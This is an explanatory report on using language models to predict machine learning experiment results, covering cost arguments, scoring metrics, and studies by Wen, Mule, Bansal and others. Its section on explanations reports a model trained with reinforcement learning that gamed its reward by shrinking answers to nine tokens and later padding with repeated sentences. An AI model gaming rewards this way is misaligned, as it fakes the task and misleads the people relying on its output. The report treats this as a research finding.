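# Language models predicting the outcomes of machine learning experiments before they are run

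## What it costs to test an idea, and how a forecast is scored

Theory rarely settles whether a new way of training a machine learning model will beat the old one, so researchers train a model each way and compare the results. Since 2025, several groups have tried to get part of the answer before running the experiment. They describe the experiment to a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude) and ask it to predict the result. They do this because language models now also propose experiments and write the code for them, and they produce far more than anyone can run.

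In this report, a *candidate* is an untested idea, code change or complete program. A *run* tests a candidate by training or evaluating a model and measuring the result. The *proposer* is the model that generates candidates, and the *forecaster* is the model that predicts their results. One model can do both jobs. Papers also call the forecaster a research world model, a preference model or a reward model.

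### One change, measured against a reference

An experiment starts from a reference system, a working program with a known score on some metric. The researcher changes one thing, keeps the rest fixed and measures the score again. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which the reference system was a simple statistical classifier that used word frequencies and had a log loss of 0.432. Log loss penalises a model for giving the right answer a low probability, so lower is better. A language model proposed adding a second classifier and averaging the two classifiers' predictions, and after training the log loss was 0.361. The *gain* is the change in score relative to the reference, with the sign chosen so that a positive gain is an improvement. In this example the gain was 0.071.

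Changing one thing at a time lets a researcher attribute any gain to that change. When a new system combines several changes, its designers often run an *ablation*, in which they remove or alter one part and rerun the system to see how much of the gain disappears.

Chance complicates testing an idea, because training begins from random initial weights and goes through the data in a random order. A number called the seed fixes both, so the same program gets a different score with a different seed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) compares rerunning an unchanged recipe to measuring one object twice to learn the precision of the ruler. In that project, the variance between training runs was roughly twice the sampling variance that papers usually report. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, retrained a reference model for mathematics 21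 times and got scores with a standard deviation of 0.586 percentage points, so a change that appears to add half a point there may have had no effect.

More runs solve this problem, but the number needed rises quickly as the difference gets smaller. If scores vary between seeds with standard deviation σ, an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the conventional 5% significance level takes about n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/Δ² runs on each side. *What Broke & Why* (2026) works this out for reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards. With the σ of 5 points measured there, a 5-point gain takes 16 seeds on each side, a 3-point gain 44 and a 2-point gain about 99.

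Few researchers repeat a training run with many random seeds. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) uses three seeds for most of its models and cites comparisons between models of 1 to 8 billion parameters that rest on a single run per method. *Signal and Noise* (2025) treats reseeding large training runs as too expensive and instead estimates the noise from how much the score varies across the last saved copies of the model from one run. A forecast is therefore often scored against a single noisy measurement.

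### Why proposing outpaces testing

Researchers measure the computing time for a run in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one AI chip working for an hour. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a training run of a 486-million-parameter model, very small by current standards, takes about 45 GPU-hours on B200 chips. A training scheme that scored every proposed idea with a real run would need tens of thousands of such runs.

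Wang and colleagues collected 2,653 experiments from nine research settings. The average experiment took 16 H100 GPU-hours in the setting that used the least compute, tuning how fast a finished model produces text, and about 407 in the setting that used the most, reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter model that writes code. In the median setting, it took 42.3 GPU-hours, or roughly $127. Having a language model forecast the outcomes of 16 candidates cost about $6.30 in total.

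AI research agents, which propose, write and run their own experiments in a loop, can also write more experiments than they have the computing time to run. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) had an agent write 15 candidates at each step of its search and run only one. The agent had 24 hours on one H200 chip for each task, so a full evaluation of 20 tasks, each repeated ten times, occupied 200 chips for a day. That was too much computing for routine development, so the team developed their forecaster on recorded results from older runs.

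Most candidates also fail to help. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy left an agent working for two days on the training of a small language model, and it found 20 improvements in 700 experiments, or one in 35 (Fortune, 2026). At that pace, about four minutes per experiment, running a candidate is nearly as quick as forecasting its result, so there is little reason to forecast. But at 42 GPU-hours each, the same 700 experiments would take about 30,000 GPU-hours, and a good guess about which ones to skip would be valuable.

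### What to ask a forecaster, and what to show it

The simplest forecast is a prediction of which of two candidates will score higher. Foster and colleagues chose this format after finding in early trials that language models predicted absolute scores unreliably. To choose among 15 candidates, they run a knockout tournament, which takes 14 comparisons instead of the 105 needed to compare every pair.

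Another option is to ask the forecaster to rank the whole list. Pairwise answers do not always produce a consistent ranking, because a forecaster may favour A over B, B over C and C over A.

A numerical forecast also gives the size of the gain. Bansal and colleagues ask for the score after the change. Wang and colleagues ask for the median gain over imagined repeats of the run, so that one freak result would have little effect. Ideas can be ranked by these numbers, which also help show whether any of them is worth testing. A ranking of four bad ideas still puts one first, but a forecast gain of −1 for the top idea is a reason to run none of them.

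The most ambitious task is to predict the full output of the run, including whether the program crashes, what it prints and what it scores. Wang and colleagues describe a precedent called WMRL, which has a language model predict the outcome of running an agent's program and uses the resulting scores as training rewards.

Accuracy also depends on what the forecaster gets to read. At minimum, it reads a description of the idea in words. Adding the code, usually as a "diff" that lists the lines removed and added, settles choices that the words leave open, such as which extra data to use. Bansal and colleagues also tried adding a "data card" describing the dataset, along with its first 20 rows. The forecaster can also read past results. Wang and colleagues supply *experiment records*, stored descriptions of earlier experiments with their measured gains, and Foster and colleagues show the forecaster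 earlier programs from the same search with their scores. The forecaster may also get to do a *pilot run*, a short, reduced version of the experiment, but its prediction then rests partly on a small measurement and is no longer purely a forecast.

### Scoring the forecast: four candidates

Suppose a forecaster predicts the gains of four candidates, and someone then runs all four.

| Candidate | Actual gain | Predicted gain | Actual rank | Predicted rank |
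| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | +3 | +1 | 1 | 2 |
| B | +1 | +2 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| D | −2 | −1 | 4 | 4 |

**Pairwise accuracy** is the share of pairs in which the forecaster picks the candidate that scored higher. Four candidates make six pairs, and the forecaster gets only A against B wrong, so its accuracy is 5/6, or 83%. Random guessing would get about 50%. The figure depends heavily on which pairs are tested. Foster and colleagues discard pairs whose normalised scores differ by less than 0.01, because noise alone could decide them. Removing these near-ties makes the test easier.

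**Rank correlation** (Spearman's) compares the two orders and ranges from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for a perfect match. It equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a candidate's two ranks and n is the number of candidates. Here that is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Some papers instead use Kendall's tau, which is the number of correctly ordered pairs minus the number of wrongly ordered ones, divided by the total number of pairs. Here that is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

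**Regret** is the gain lost because the best candidate was not among those chosen to run. With money for one run, the researcher tries B and gets +1, while A would have given +3, so the regret is 2. With money for two runs, the researcher tries both A and B, and the regret is zero. A forecaster that ordered A and B correctly but swapped C and D would have the same pairwise accuracy and rank correlation, but zero regret even with one run. Those two measures penalize a mistake at the bottom of the list as heavily as one at the top, while a researcher choosing what to run cares mostly about the top.

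**R²** is the squared correlation between predicted and actual gains, and it ranges from 0 to 1. In the example it is 0.55. It depends on the sizes of the gains as well as their order, but doubling every prediction would leave it unchanged, so it doesn't measure whether the predicted sizes are right. To check the sizes, Bansal and colleagues fit a line to the predictions as a function of the actual gains and look at its slope. Here the slope is 0.46, so the prediction rises by less than half a point, on average, for each extra point of actual gain. The mean absolute error, which is the average distance between predicted and actual gains, also measures errors in size. Here it is 1 point.

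Bansal and colleagues prefer R² because it can be used to estimate how good the top-ranked candidate in a long list will be. If predicted and actual gains follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, a candidate whose prediction is z standard deviations above the mean has an expected gain r·z standard deviations above the mean. Averaged over many lists, the top-ranked candidate therefore has a fraction r = √R² of the best candidate's advantage over the average one. The fraction can be quite different in a single list. In the toy example, √R² is 0.74, but B has only a fifth of A's advantage (0.5 points above the mean, against 2.5).

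**Calibration** is how closely a forecaster's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If the forecaster had given 80% confidence to each of its six pairwise picks, getting five right would fit well, but 99% confidence in each would have been too high. For numerical forecasts, the equivalent check is coverage: an interval of one standard deviation either side of the prediction should contain the actual gain about 68% of the time. Intervals of ±1.5 around the predictions above contain three of the four actual gains, which is reasonable, while intervals of ±0.5 contain only one.

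**The noise floor** is the error that even a perfect forecaster would make, because repeated runs of the same experiment give different results. Suppose the gains in the table are the true averages, and single runs are normally distributed around them with a standard deviation of 1 point. A forecaster that knew the averages exactly would still miss a single run by 0.8 points on average, and new runs of B and C would rank in the wrong order about 24% of the time. Bansal and colleagues ran each idea only once, so they don't know how high a perfect forecaster could score on their data.

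**The compute multiplier** measures a researcher's skill by the experimental compute it saves. It is the compute a reference researcher needs to reach a given score, divided by the compute this researcher needs to reach the same score. If all runs use the same amount of compute, a researcher working down the forecaster's list reaches A on the second run, and one choosing at random needs 2.5 runs on average, so the multiplier is 1.25. Human researchers differ on this measure partly because they differ in *research taste*, their skill at choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results.

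### Forecasters before language models, and the first that used them

Predicting results to save runs is an old idea. Snoek, Larochelle and Adams (2012), in *Practical Bayesian Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms*, applied it to hyperparameters, the settings a researcher fixes before training, such as how large a step the model takes at each update. They fitted a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives every untried setting a predicted score and an uncertainty, to the results of past runs. Researchers call a model that stands in for the real experiment a *surrogate*. They then ran the setting with the highest expected improvement over the best result so far, and repeated the process. Others built performance predictors for neural network design, and White, Zela and colleagues (2021) compared 31 of them in *How Powerful are Performance Predictors in Neural Architecture Search?*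 Some learn from hundreds of fully trained networks. Some train the candidate partway and extrapolate, as *Accelerating Neural Architecture Search using Performance Prediction* (2017) does to stop weak runs early. Others compute a statistic from a single batch of data, or train one large network whose weights all the candidates share.

Researchers first used language models here to replace these surrogates. Liu, Astorga and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models to Enhance Bayesian Optimization*, gave GPT-3.5 the settings and accuracy of past trials as text and had it predict the accuracy of a new setting. They repeated the query with the trials in shuffled order to estimate uncertainty. Their system, LLAMBO, predicted more accurately than a Gaussian process, especially when it had few trials to go on, but the Gaussian process was better calibrated. Jawahar, Abdul-Mageed and colleagues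 (2023), in *LLM Performance Predictors are good initializers for Architecture Search*, showed GPT-4 ten designs for translation models with their scores and asked it to score others. Its average error was 0.29 points of BLEU, a measure of translation quality, against 0.97 for the best older predictor. It ranked the designs less accurately, with a Kendall's tau of 0.68 against 0.78. Even so, a small network trained to imitate GPT-4's predictions cut search time by about half when it was used for the first half of the search.

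Language models can predict from a written description of an experiment or from its code. Older surrogates work on a fixed list of settings, so they can't handle a change like "average the predictions with a second model" unless someone has already added a setting for it. In an ablation to test how much the words contribute, Liu and colleagues deleted the problem description and replaced each hyperparameter's name with a symbol, leaving the numbers unchanged. Both accuracy and calibration got worse. Rychert, Spagnolo and Posashkov (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of Large Language Model Bayesian Optimization*, found the same with the open model Llama 3.1 70B, but in their tests LLAMBO fitted the numbers of a single task less well than the classical surrogates did. The disagreement between the two studies suggests that the lasting advantage comes from the model's prior knowledge of machine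 learning, and much less from its ability to fit curves.

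## Judging which of two research ideas will win, tested against experts

If a language model's advantage comes from what it already knows about machine learning, it might be able to judge an idea from a description alone, without scores from earlier trials. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) built the first large test of this in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. Each question describes two methods for reaching the same research goal, such as two ways to "jailbreak" a chatbot (get it to answer requests it should refuse). The goal comes with a set of benchmarks (standard tests with a numerical score), and the forecaster has to pick the method that scored better on more of them.

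### From conference papers to idea pairs

Running both methods in thousands of pairs would have cost far too much, so the team used results other researchers had published. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, did most of the extraction. It took the goal, method names and scores from the results tables of papers from ten AI conferences, covering language, vision, robotics and general machine learning. It then summarised each method, under instructions to leave out any results. Papers tend to describe their baselines (the older methods they compete with) briefly and sometimes unfairly, so the pipeline followed the citation for each baseline and summarised the original paper. It dropped any method for which it couldn't find a valid reference.

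Wen and colleagues only paired methods from the same paper, because two papers may prepare the data differently or use different hyperparameters. The winner of each pair was the method that did better on a majority of the benchmarks. They removed ties and pairs with fewer than three benchmarks. The remaining pairs had a little over three benchmarks on average, so one noisy score can decide a close pair. The majority vote also doesn't account for how much better the winner did.

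Language models make mistakes when they read tables, so 16 students in computer science or electronic engineering checked the test pairs against the original papers. The most common error was getting the direction of a metric wrong. A high attack success rate, for instance, is good in a paper about attacks but bad in one about defences. The students earned $5 for each pair, lost $3 if a second checker found a mistake, and earned $3 for finding someone else's. New checkers reviewed 400 random pairs in each of four rounds, and the share of wrong labels they found fell from 11% in the first round to 2.5% in the last.

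This left 1,585 test pairs, the same number as in the NeurIPS 2025 proceedings version of *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. The forecaster is built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, whose training data ends on June 1, 2024, and every test pair includes at least one idea published after that date. Another 6,000 pairs from before that date served as training data.

### Reading the literature before answering

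The forecaster starts with a literature search. GPT-4.1 takes the goal, the two ideas and the search results so far, determines whether more information is needed and, if so, writes a new query. At least one of the ideas is new, so no earlier paper can contain the comparison, and the query instead targets related ideas or work on one component of the new method. A search engine returns 15 papers, all from before June 2024. A language model then summarises each paper in relation to the query, and a further check removes irrelevant papers.

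GPT-4.1 predicted much better when it read summaries of whole papers than when it read only abstracts. On 600 of the test pairs, it scored 42.0% with no search, 38.8% with only the abstracts of the papers it found, and 53.0% with summaries of the whole papers. Abstracts rarely include ablations or comparisons with particular baselines, and Wen and colleagues found that relying on abstracts biased the model towards older ideas.

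The larger improvement came from fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task. GPT-4.1 with the search scored about 52% on the full test set before fine-tuning and 77.0% after. OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, did about as well as the untuned GPT-4.1 or slightly better. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on the same pairs raised its score only from 45.0% to 53.7%. The team suspects that GPT-4.1 gained more because it reasons better and was trained on more recent research than GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose training data ends in September 2021.

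They also tried to teach the model to reason before it answered. For each training pair, GPT-4.1 wrote several chains of reasoning, and the team discarded those that reached the wrong answer and fine-tuned the model on one of the rest. The model scored 48.0% when they picked the chain at random and 47.8% when a language model picked it, both lower than without fine-tuning. They argue that a model this close to guessing writes mostly unsound reasoning. Discarding chains with wrong answers helps little, because with two options bad reasoning still leads to the right answer about half the time.

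### What a coin would score

These percentages are lower than ordinary pairwise accuracy because Wen and colleagues count a pair as correct only if the forecaster picks the actual winner twice, once with the ideas in each order. They swap the order because language models often favour an option for its position.

Because a forecast counts only if it is right in both orders, the score expected from guessing depends on how the guesses are made. A coin flipped separately for each order is right both times with probability ½ × ½, or 25%. A model that always picks the first option scores zero. To get 50% by guessing, a forecaster has to pick one idea per pair and keep that choice in both orders. The paper describes untuned models as no better than random guessing, but a score of 52% is at chance only if the guesses are consistent in this way.

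When the two answers conflict, exactly one of them is right. The average accuracy of a single answer is therefore s + (1 − c)/2, where s is the score and c is the share of pairs with consistent answers. The paper does not report c, so single-answer accuracy for untuned GPT-4.1, with s at 52%, could be anywhere from 52% to 76%. Part of the rise to 77% may have come from the model learning to ignore the order of the options rather than from better judgement of ideas.

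### Twenty-five researchers and 45 pairs

Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that works on language models, to test how well people do at this. The 45 pairs of ideas covered five topics: long texts, alignment, reasoning, agents and efficiency. Each topic had five researchers and between 6 and 12 pairs. Of the researchers, 68% had published on their topic, and they had written 18.6 papers on average. Each researcher picked a winner for every pair in their topic and wrote down their reasons, which took an average of 9.1 minutes per pair. The team threw out three of the 225 judgements because the researcher had already read about both ideas.

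| Forecaster | Correct, of 45 | Accuracy | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority vote of five experts | 22 | 48.9% | 35–63% |
| Best expert on each topic | 27 | 60.0% | 45–73% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 with search | 29 | 64.4% | 50–77% |

The system beat the majority vote by only seven pairs, which is weak evidence that it predicts better than the experts. If the system and the experts made unrelated mistakes, the system alone would be right on about 15 pairs and the experts alone on about 8. Chance would split those 23 pairs at least that unevenly about one time in five. Reliably detecting an advantage of this size, by the 80% standard used earlier for random seeds, would take around 160 pairs. The scoring somewhat favours the experts, since they answered each question once and could not lose a pair by contradicting themselves.

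There is better evidence that the experts were close to guessing. Individual experts agreed with the majority of their group 75.1% of the time, which the paper notes is about the same as the agreement between reviewers at a large conference. But five people flipping coins would agree with their own majority 69% of the time. Taking the best expert on each topic gives a score of 60.0%, but the team identified the best experts by their scores on these same pairs. With nine pairs per topic, the best of five coin-flippers would average about 69%.

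The trial gives good reason to doubt that a researcher can tell which method will win after reading two summaries for nine minutes, and weaker reason to think that the system is better at it. The pairs came from what Wen and colleagues call a challenging subset, on which the system did much worse than its 77% overall. Most researchers also think about an idea for much longer than nine minutes before they spend weeks on it.

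### Shortcuts, and papers in which the authors win

A forecaster trained on published results could learn what winning ideas usually look like without learning much about why methods work. Wen and colleagues tested for this by splitting the test pairs according to a superficial feature. A system that relied on the feature would do well when the winning idea had it and badly when the losing idea did.

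They designed three of these tests by hand. Accuracy was nearly the same whether the newer or the older idea had won, and slightly higher when the winner had the longer description. In the third test, they added the names of famous labs, such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to the losing idea's description, and this had little effect on the system's predictions.

They also used a language model to look for shortcuts the system might be taking. It compared ideas the system had preferred with ideas it had rejected, five pairs at a time, and proposed 500 differences between them, of which 289 passed a check on the whole test set. Averaged over these 289 features, the system was right on 81.3% of pairs when the winner had the feature and 68.5% when it didn't. Some gap is inevitable, since each feature began as a guess about which ideas the system prefers. But for 34 of the features, accuracy fell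 below 62% when the winner lacked the feature, and most of these 34 had to do with an idea being more complex or more specialised. The team accepts that the system may still rely on spurious features.

Pairing ideas within a paper creates a more serious problem, because authors usually report that their own method won. Ebiele, Bendechache and Brennan (2026), in *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation*, measured how often this happens with methods for choosing which input variables a model should use. In a sample of 28 papers published between 1994 and 2025, new methods beat every baseline on 78% of datasets on average. The figure was 100% for papers from before 2010 and 68.5% for those from the 2020s, which tested on more datasets and against more baselines. A new method's record against any single baseline would be at least as good. If the papers behind the idea pairs are similar, a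 forecaster could get close to 77% by identifying the paper's own idea and picking it.

The recency test addresses this worry well. A paper's own method is normally the newest one in it, so a forecaster that always picked that method would get nearly every pair right when the newer idea had won and nearly every pair wrong when the older one had. The system's accuracy was about the same in both cases, so it can't have been relying mainly on this rule.

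The published winner may not be the better method. Authors may tune their own method more carefully than its rivals, or report the datasets on which it does best. Ebiele and colleagues point to deep networks designed for tables of data, which beat older tree-based methods in the papers that introduced them. When other researchers repeated the comparison on the same datasets, the tree-based methods did better. A forecaster trained on such papers learns to predict what authors will report, which may differ from what a neutral rerun would find.

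Untuned models may have a related bias. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) argues that language models overestimate the chance of success because they learn from a literature that leaves out most failures. It proposes to test this by giving models the starting information for 200 to 500 completed clinical trials and comparing their predictions with the outcomes. The paper only proposes this test, so the size of the bias is still unknown. Asking which of two ideas will win avoids part of the bias, because a forecaster that is too optimistic about every idea can still rank two of them correctly, unless one is a new proposal and the other an established baseline.

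Results can also leak through the wording of the question. The cut-off date keeps the newer idea out of GPT-4.1's training data, and the search covers only older papers. But the model that wrote the summaries was given the whole paper, including the results. It was told to leave them out, but it could still have described a winning method slightly more confidently or in more detail.

### Thirty-three unpublished comparisons

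In practice, a forecaster would judge unpublished ideas, many of which would fail. Wen and colleagues ran a small test of this with 35 ideas for new ways to prompt language models. An AI agent had written about half of the ideas and NLP experts the rest. Other researchers had carried them out, spending an average of 103 hours on each, and written up the results without releasing them. Wen's team paired each idea with its baseline and removed the ties, which left 33 pairs. The system picked the winner in 21 of them (63.6%).

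Random guessing would get at least 21 of the 33 pairs right about 8% of the time, and the 95% interval for the forecaster's accuracy runs from 47% to 78%. The paper does not report how many of the new ideas beat their baselines. If 20 of the 33 had failed, for example, always choosing the baseline would have scored 61%. The forecaster could not have read the results in its training data, but the summaries could still have leaked them, because these too came from papers that contained the results.

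The ideas appear to come from a larger experiment that also shows how poorly experts judge ideas in advance. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers each carried out one randomly assigned idea. Experts had written 19 of the ideas, and a language model had written the other 24. Reviewers had scored the ideas beforehand, and 58 reviewers scored the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from. On a ten-point scale for effectiveness, scores for the language model's ideas fell from 6.0 before execution to 4.1 after, while scores for the experts' ideas stayed at 4.8.

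Within each group, scores before and after execution were only weakly correlated in most cases. Among the language model's ideas, those that reviewers found more exciting in advance tended to become the less exciting projects. The scores were subjective ratings given by different people before and after, which would weaken any correlation. Still, the result fits with the 48.9% in the expert trial, which used a quite different method. Si and colleagues found that reviewers of the finished projects noticed weaknesses that reviewers of the proposals had missed.

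### Smaller models trained on leaderboards

About a year after the first benchmark, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) examined whether the task needs a frontier model. The team fine-tuned two open 8-billion-parameter models, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's Llama 3.1, and compared them with untuned models from OpenAI and Google.

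Their data came from Papers with Code, a website that kept a leaderboard of published scores for each benchmark. They collected 1,918 NLP leaderboards shortly before the site shut down, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro describe each method without its name, date or results. They checked the test set by hand and found that about 4% of the descriptions were incomplete and 8% contained errors, which they corrected or removed. The final dataset has 11,488 pairs, 869 of them for testing.

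Each pair concerns a single benchmark, so the forecaster has to consider what kind of method does well on that benchmark. The two methods usually come from different papers. Wen and colleagues paired methods within a paper, which protected against mismatched experimental set-ups. Pairing across papers loses that protection, but it should reduce the advantage a method has in the paper that proposes it, since most leaderboard entries are methods reported by their own developers.

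Mule and colleagues kept only pairs whose scores differed by roughly one, two or three standard deviations of the scores on that leaderboard. They excluded pairs closer than 0.8 standard deviations, so the test contains no near-ties. They also split ideas between training and testing at random within each period, whereas the earlier benchmark used a cut-off date, so the model could learn from results newer than the ones it had to predict.

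They used the same strict scoring, which requires a model to be right in both orders, and reported how often each model was consistent, so we can calculate the accuracy of a single answer with the formula above.

| Model | Strict score | Consistent answers | Accuracy of a single answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 8B, untuned | 20.1% | 29% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untuned | 30.0% | 52% | 54% |
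| Gemini 2.5 Flash, untuned | 40.7% | 59% | 61% |
| GPT-5, untuned, high reasoning effort | 61.1% | 89% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on winners | 56.5% | 70% | 71% |
| Qwen3 8B, fine-tuned on winners | 77.1% | 94% | 80% |

Fine-tuning raised Qwen3's strict score from 20.1% to 77.1%. A good part of that gain came from correcting its tendency to choose answers by position, but its single-answer accuracy also rose substantially, from 56% to 80%. GPT-5 outscored every other untuned model, and showing it three solved examples first made no real difference. Because GPT-5 was not fine-tuned, the comparison shows that a small fine-tuned model can beat a large general-purpose one from 2025, but not that size is unimportant.

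### How much of this is just picking the newer idea?

Later entries on a leaderboard tend to score higher. When the two ideas in a test pair came from different years, the newer one won 72% of the time. A forecaster that always picked the newer idea, and guessed at random when both came from the same year, would score 67% overall, better than GPT-5. On the pairs with the widest gaps, it would score 84%, compared with 85% for the fine-tuned Qwen3.

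The descriptions contain no dates, but a model can often guess an idea's age from the techniques it uses. Qwen3 does more than pick the newer idea, because it scored 70% on the pairs in which the older idea won, where always picking the newer one would score zero. But it scored higher, 85%, when the newer idea won. Mule and colleagues argue that favoring newer ideas is legitimate because newer methods tend to be stronger.

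That describes the leaderboards fairly, but it is of little use to someone choosing between candidates that a proposer has just written, which are all the same age. Pairs from the same year come closest to that situation, and Qwen3 scored 65% on them.

Accuracy also fell on data unlike the training data. Another test used only results from 2024 or later, taken from 46 leaderboards outside NLP in areas such as speech synthesis and molecular properties. On these 705 pairs, which had no minimum gap, the strict score of the Qwen3 model that had learned only the winners dropped to 45.7%. The team's best model scored 49.1% and GPT-5 scored 46.0%. Because answers were consistent about 80% of the time, these scores correspond to single-answer accuracies between 54% and 59%, only a little better than chance.

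Wen and colleagues also shared a version of their own test set with 1,750 pairs. The best of the small models scored 67.5% on it without any literature search. Mule and colleagues compare this with 51.4% for the untuned GPT-4.1, but the fairer comparison is with the fine-tuned GPT-4.1, which scored 77.0% on the 1,585 published pairs. The small models were trained on other data, which may explain some of that gap.

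Leakage is harder to exclude here than in the earlier study. Alibaba has not published a cut-off date for Qwen3's training data, and many of the leaderboard results are years old. Mule and colleagues argue that memorising the winners on so many leaderboards would be difficult, and that the untuned models would have done better if they had memorised the answers. The second argument is weak, because an untuned model that chooses by the order of the two ideas will score badly whatever it remembers. Their better evidence comes from 52 pairs in which every paper dates from 2025. One fine-tuned model got 30 of them right and GPT-5 got 25, so the fine-tuned model still did better, but only by five pairs.

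### Explanations and confidence

Researchers deciding whether to drop an idea would like to know why a model predicts it will lose. Mule and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3 to explain its predictions, with a large reward for picking the winner and a small one for using the right format. Partway through training, the model stopped explaining and its responses shrank to nine tokens (words or fragments of words), which was just enough to get both rewards. It still scored 72.7%. When the team penalised short responses, the model repeated the same three or four sentences before answering.

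Training worked better when it started with 170 explanations that authors had given in their papers for why one method beat the other. After fine-tuning on these, the model scored only 37.5%, but reinforcement learning then raised its score to 71.4%, with coherent explanations. This score was about six points lower than that of the version trained only to name the winner.

The accuracy may not come from coherent explanations. A variant trained with a slightly different algorithm also reached 71.4%, but its explanations shrank to remarks such as one idea being more recent, even though the model had no dates. This variant did best both outside NLP and on the pairs from Wen and colleagues.

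The models are not very well calibrated either. The Qwen3 model trained only on winners had an average calibration error of 14 percentage points, compared with 9 for the untuned model, which was far less accurate. The fine-tuned model's picks are more reliable than the untuned model's, but those it gives an 80% chance of being right may not be right 80% of the time.

Picking the best idea from a longer list is harder than picking the better of two. Mule and colleagues compared every pair of ideas on a leaderboard and ranked the ideas by their number of wins. The Qwen3 model trained only on winners ranked the actual best idea first on 45% of the NLP leaderboards, against 35% for GPT-5. The best of the reinforcement-learning versions did so on 51%. Outside NLP, GPT-5 was slightly ahead, with 43% against 41% for the best small model. The team has not yet tested its forecasters on ideas newly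 generated by a proposer, where a wrong first choice would waste a real run.

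## Predicting how much a code change will help

Predicting how much each change will help is more useful than predicting only which will help most, because researchers can then weigh each run's likely gain against the compute it needs.

Predicting how much a change will help is also harder than predicting which of two methods will win. When two methods are compared on the same benchmark, the factors they share cancel out, including the benchmark's difficulty and typical scores. A forecaster that has to predict a score without a comparison must account for those factors correctly too.

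### Predicting a score from scratch

Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) had language models predict benchmark scores from a written description alone (*Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*). They collected 2,290 published scores of GPT-4 and GPT-4o, rescaled them to 0–100, and removed the name of the benchmark from each description. GPT-5's predictions were off by 14.7 points on average for results from 2023 and 2024, and by 14.8 for results from 2025. Always guessing the average score would have given errors of 21.4 and 23.0 points. Leaked answers probably don't explain GPT-5's advantage, because its error was about the same (15.0 points) on 79 results that had just appeared. In a small trial, seven PhD students made 20 predictions each and were off by 19.6 points on average, only about two points better than guessing the average score.

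Among the 100 largest errors, about a third came from predicting scores too close to random guessing, and another third from underestimating how mistakes build up over several steps of reasoning. Most changes to a system move its score by far less than 15 points, so forecasts this rough are little use for judging a single change. But GPT-5 did much better than chance when it only had to rank subsets of the same benchmark by difficulty.

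General-purpose language models predict a program's score poorly even when they can read its code. In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested forecasters on 1,700 programs and counted how many predicted scores came within 5% of the real one. Two general-purpose models were that close on 16% and 19% of the programs. Predicting the usual score for the task, without looking at the program, was that close on 55%. A small model fine-tuned on about 497,000 recorded runs from the same tasks was that close on 78%. The general-purpose models did worse largely because they did not know which scores are normal on each task.

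A forecaster can also learn the usual scores and still be unable to tell a good program from a bad one. In *DSWorld* (Yang, Liu and Liu, 2026), a trained forecaster's predictions were typically off by 0.14, equivalent to 14 percentage points of accuracy. On a separate set of tasks, it picked the better program only about 52% of the time.

### 269 ideas with measured gains

Bansal and colleagues gave their forecasters the current score, so the forecasters only had to predict how much it would change. They used eight tasks from MLE-bench, a benchmark built from past contests on the website Kaggle. The tasks include recognising dog breeds, predicting taxi fares and cleaning up scanned documents. For each task, the team chose a baseline program that scored near the middle of the contest's leaderboard, so that changes could raise or lower the score.

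A language model then proposed four changes to the baseline, implemented them and ran the resulting programs. It proposed two more changes to each of these four programs, making a tree of 12 ideas. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and the open-weight model Kimi K3, which anyone can download, each produced one tree per task, for a total of 288 ideas. The team excluded 19 because the run failed or a forecaster gave no usable answer, and analysed the other 269.

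The team wanted both gains and losses, so it asked for half of the ideas to improve the score and half to worsen it. A harmful idea had to be something a competent researcher might propose in good faith, with no bugs or absurd settings, and its description could not hint at the expected result.

For each idea, five models then read the task, the current code and its score, the idea and the code diff, and forecast the new score. The tasks use different metrics, so the team divided each change in score by σ, the standard deviation of all the measured score changes on that task. A change of +1σ is an improvement about as large as the typical spread of outcomes.

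| Forecaster | R² | Slope | Direction correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | 0.18 | 0.25 | 72% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 0.13 | 0.21 | 69% |

Even the best forecaster explained only half of the variance. The direction of a change was easier to predict, and every model predicted it more accurately when the team excluded changes smaller than 0.25σ, many of which could have been positive or negative by chance.

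Simple rules would predict the direction of a change correctly more than 50% of the time. Always predicting harm would be right about 57% of the time, and assuming that each change did what its proposer intended would be right about 74% of the time. These estimates come from how often the proposers got the result they were asked for. When asked for an improvement, Fable 5.1 delivered one 88% of the time, GPT-6 Astra 62% and Kimi K3 52%. When asked for a harmful change, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each improved the score 15% of the time and Kimi K3 27%. These counts include failed runs, so they are only a rough guide to the 269 ideas.

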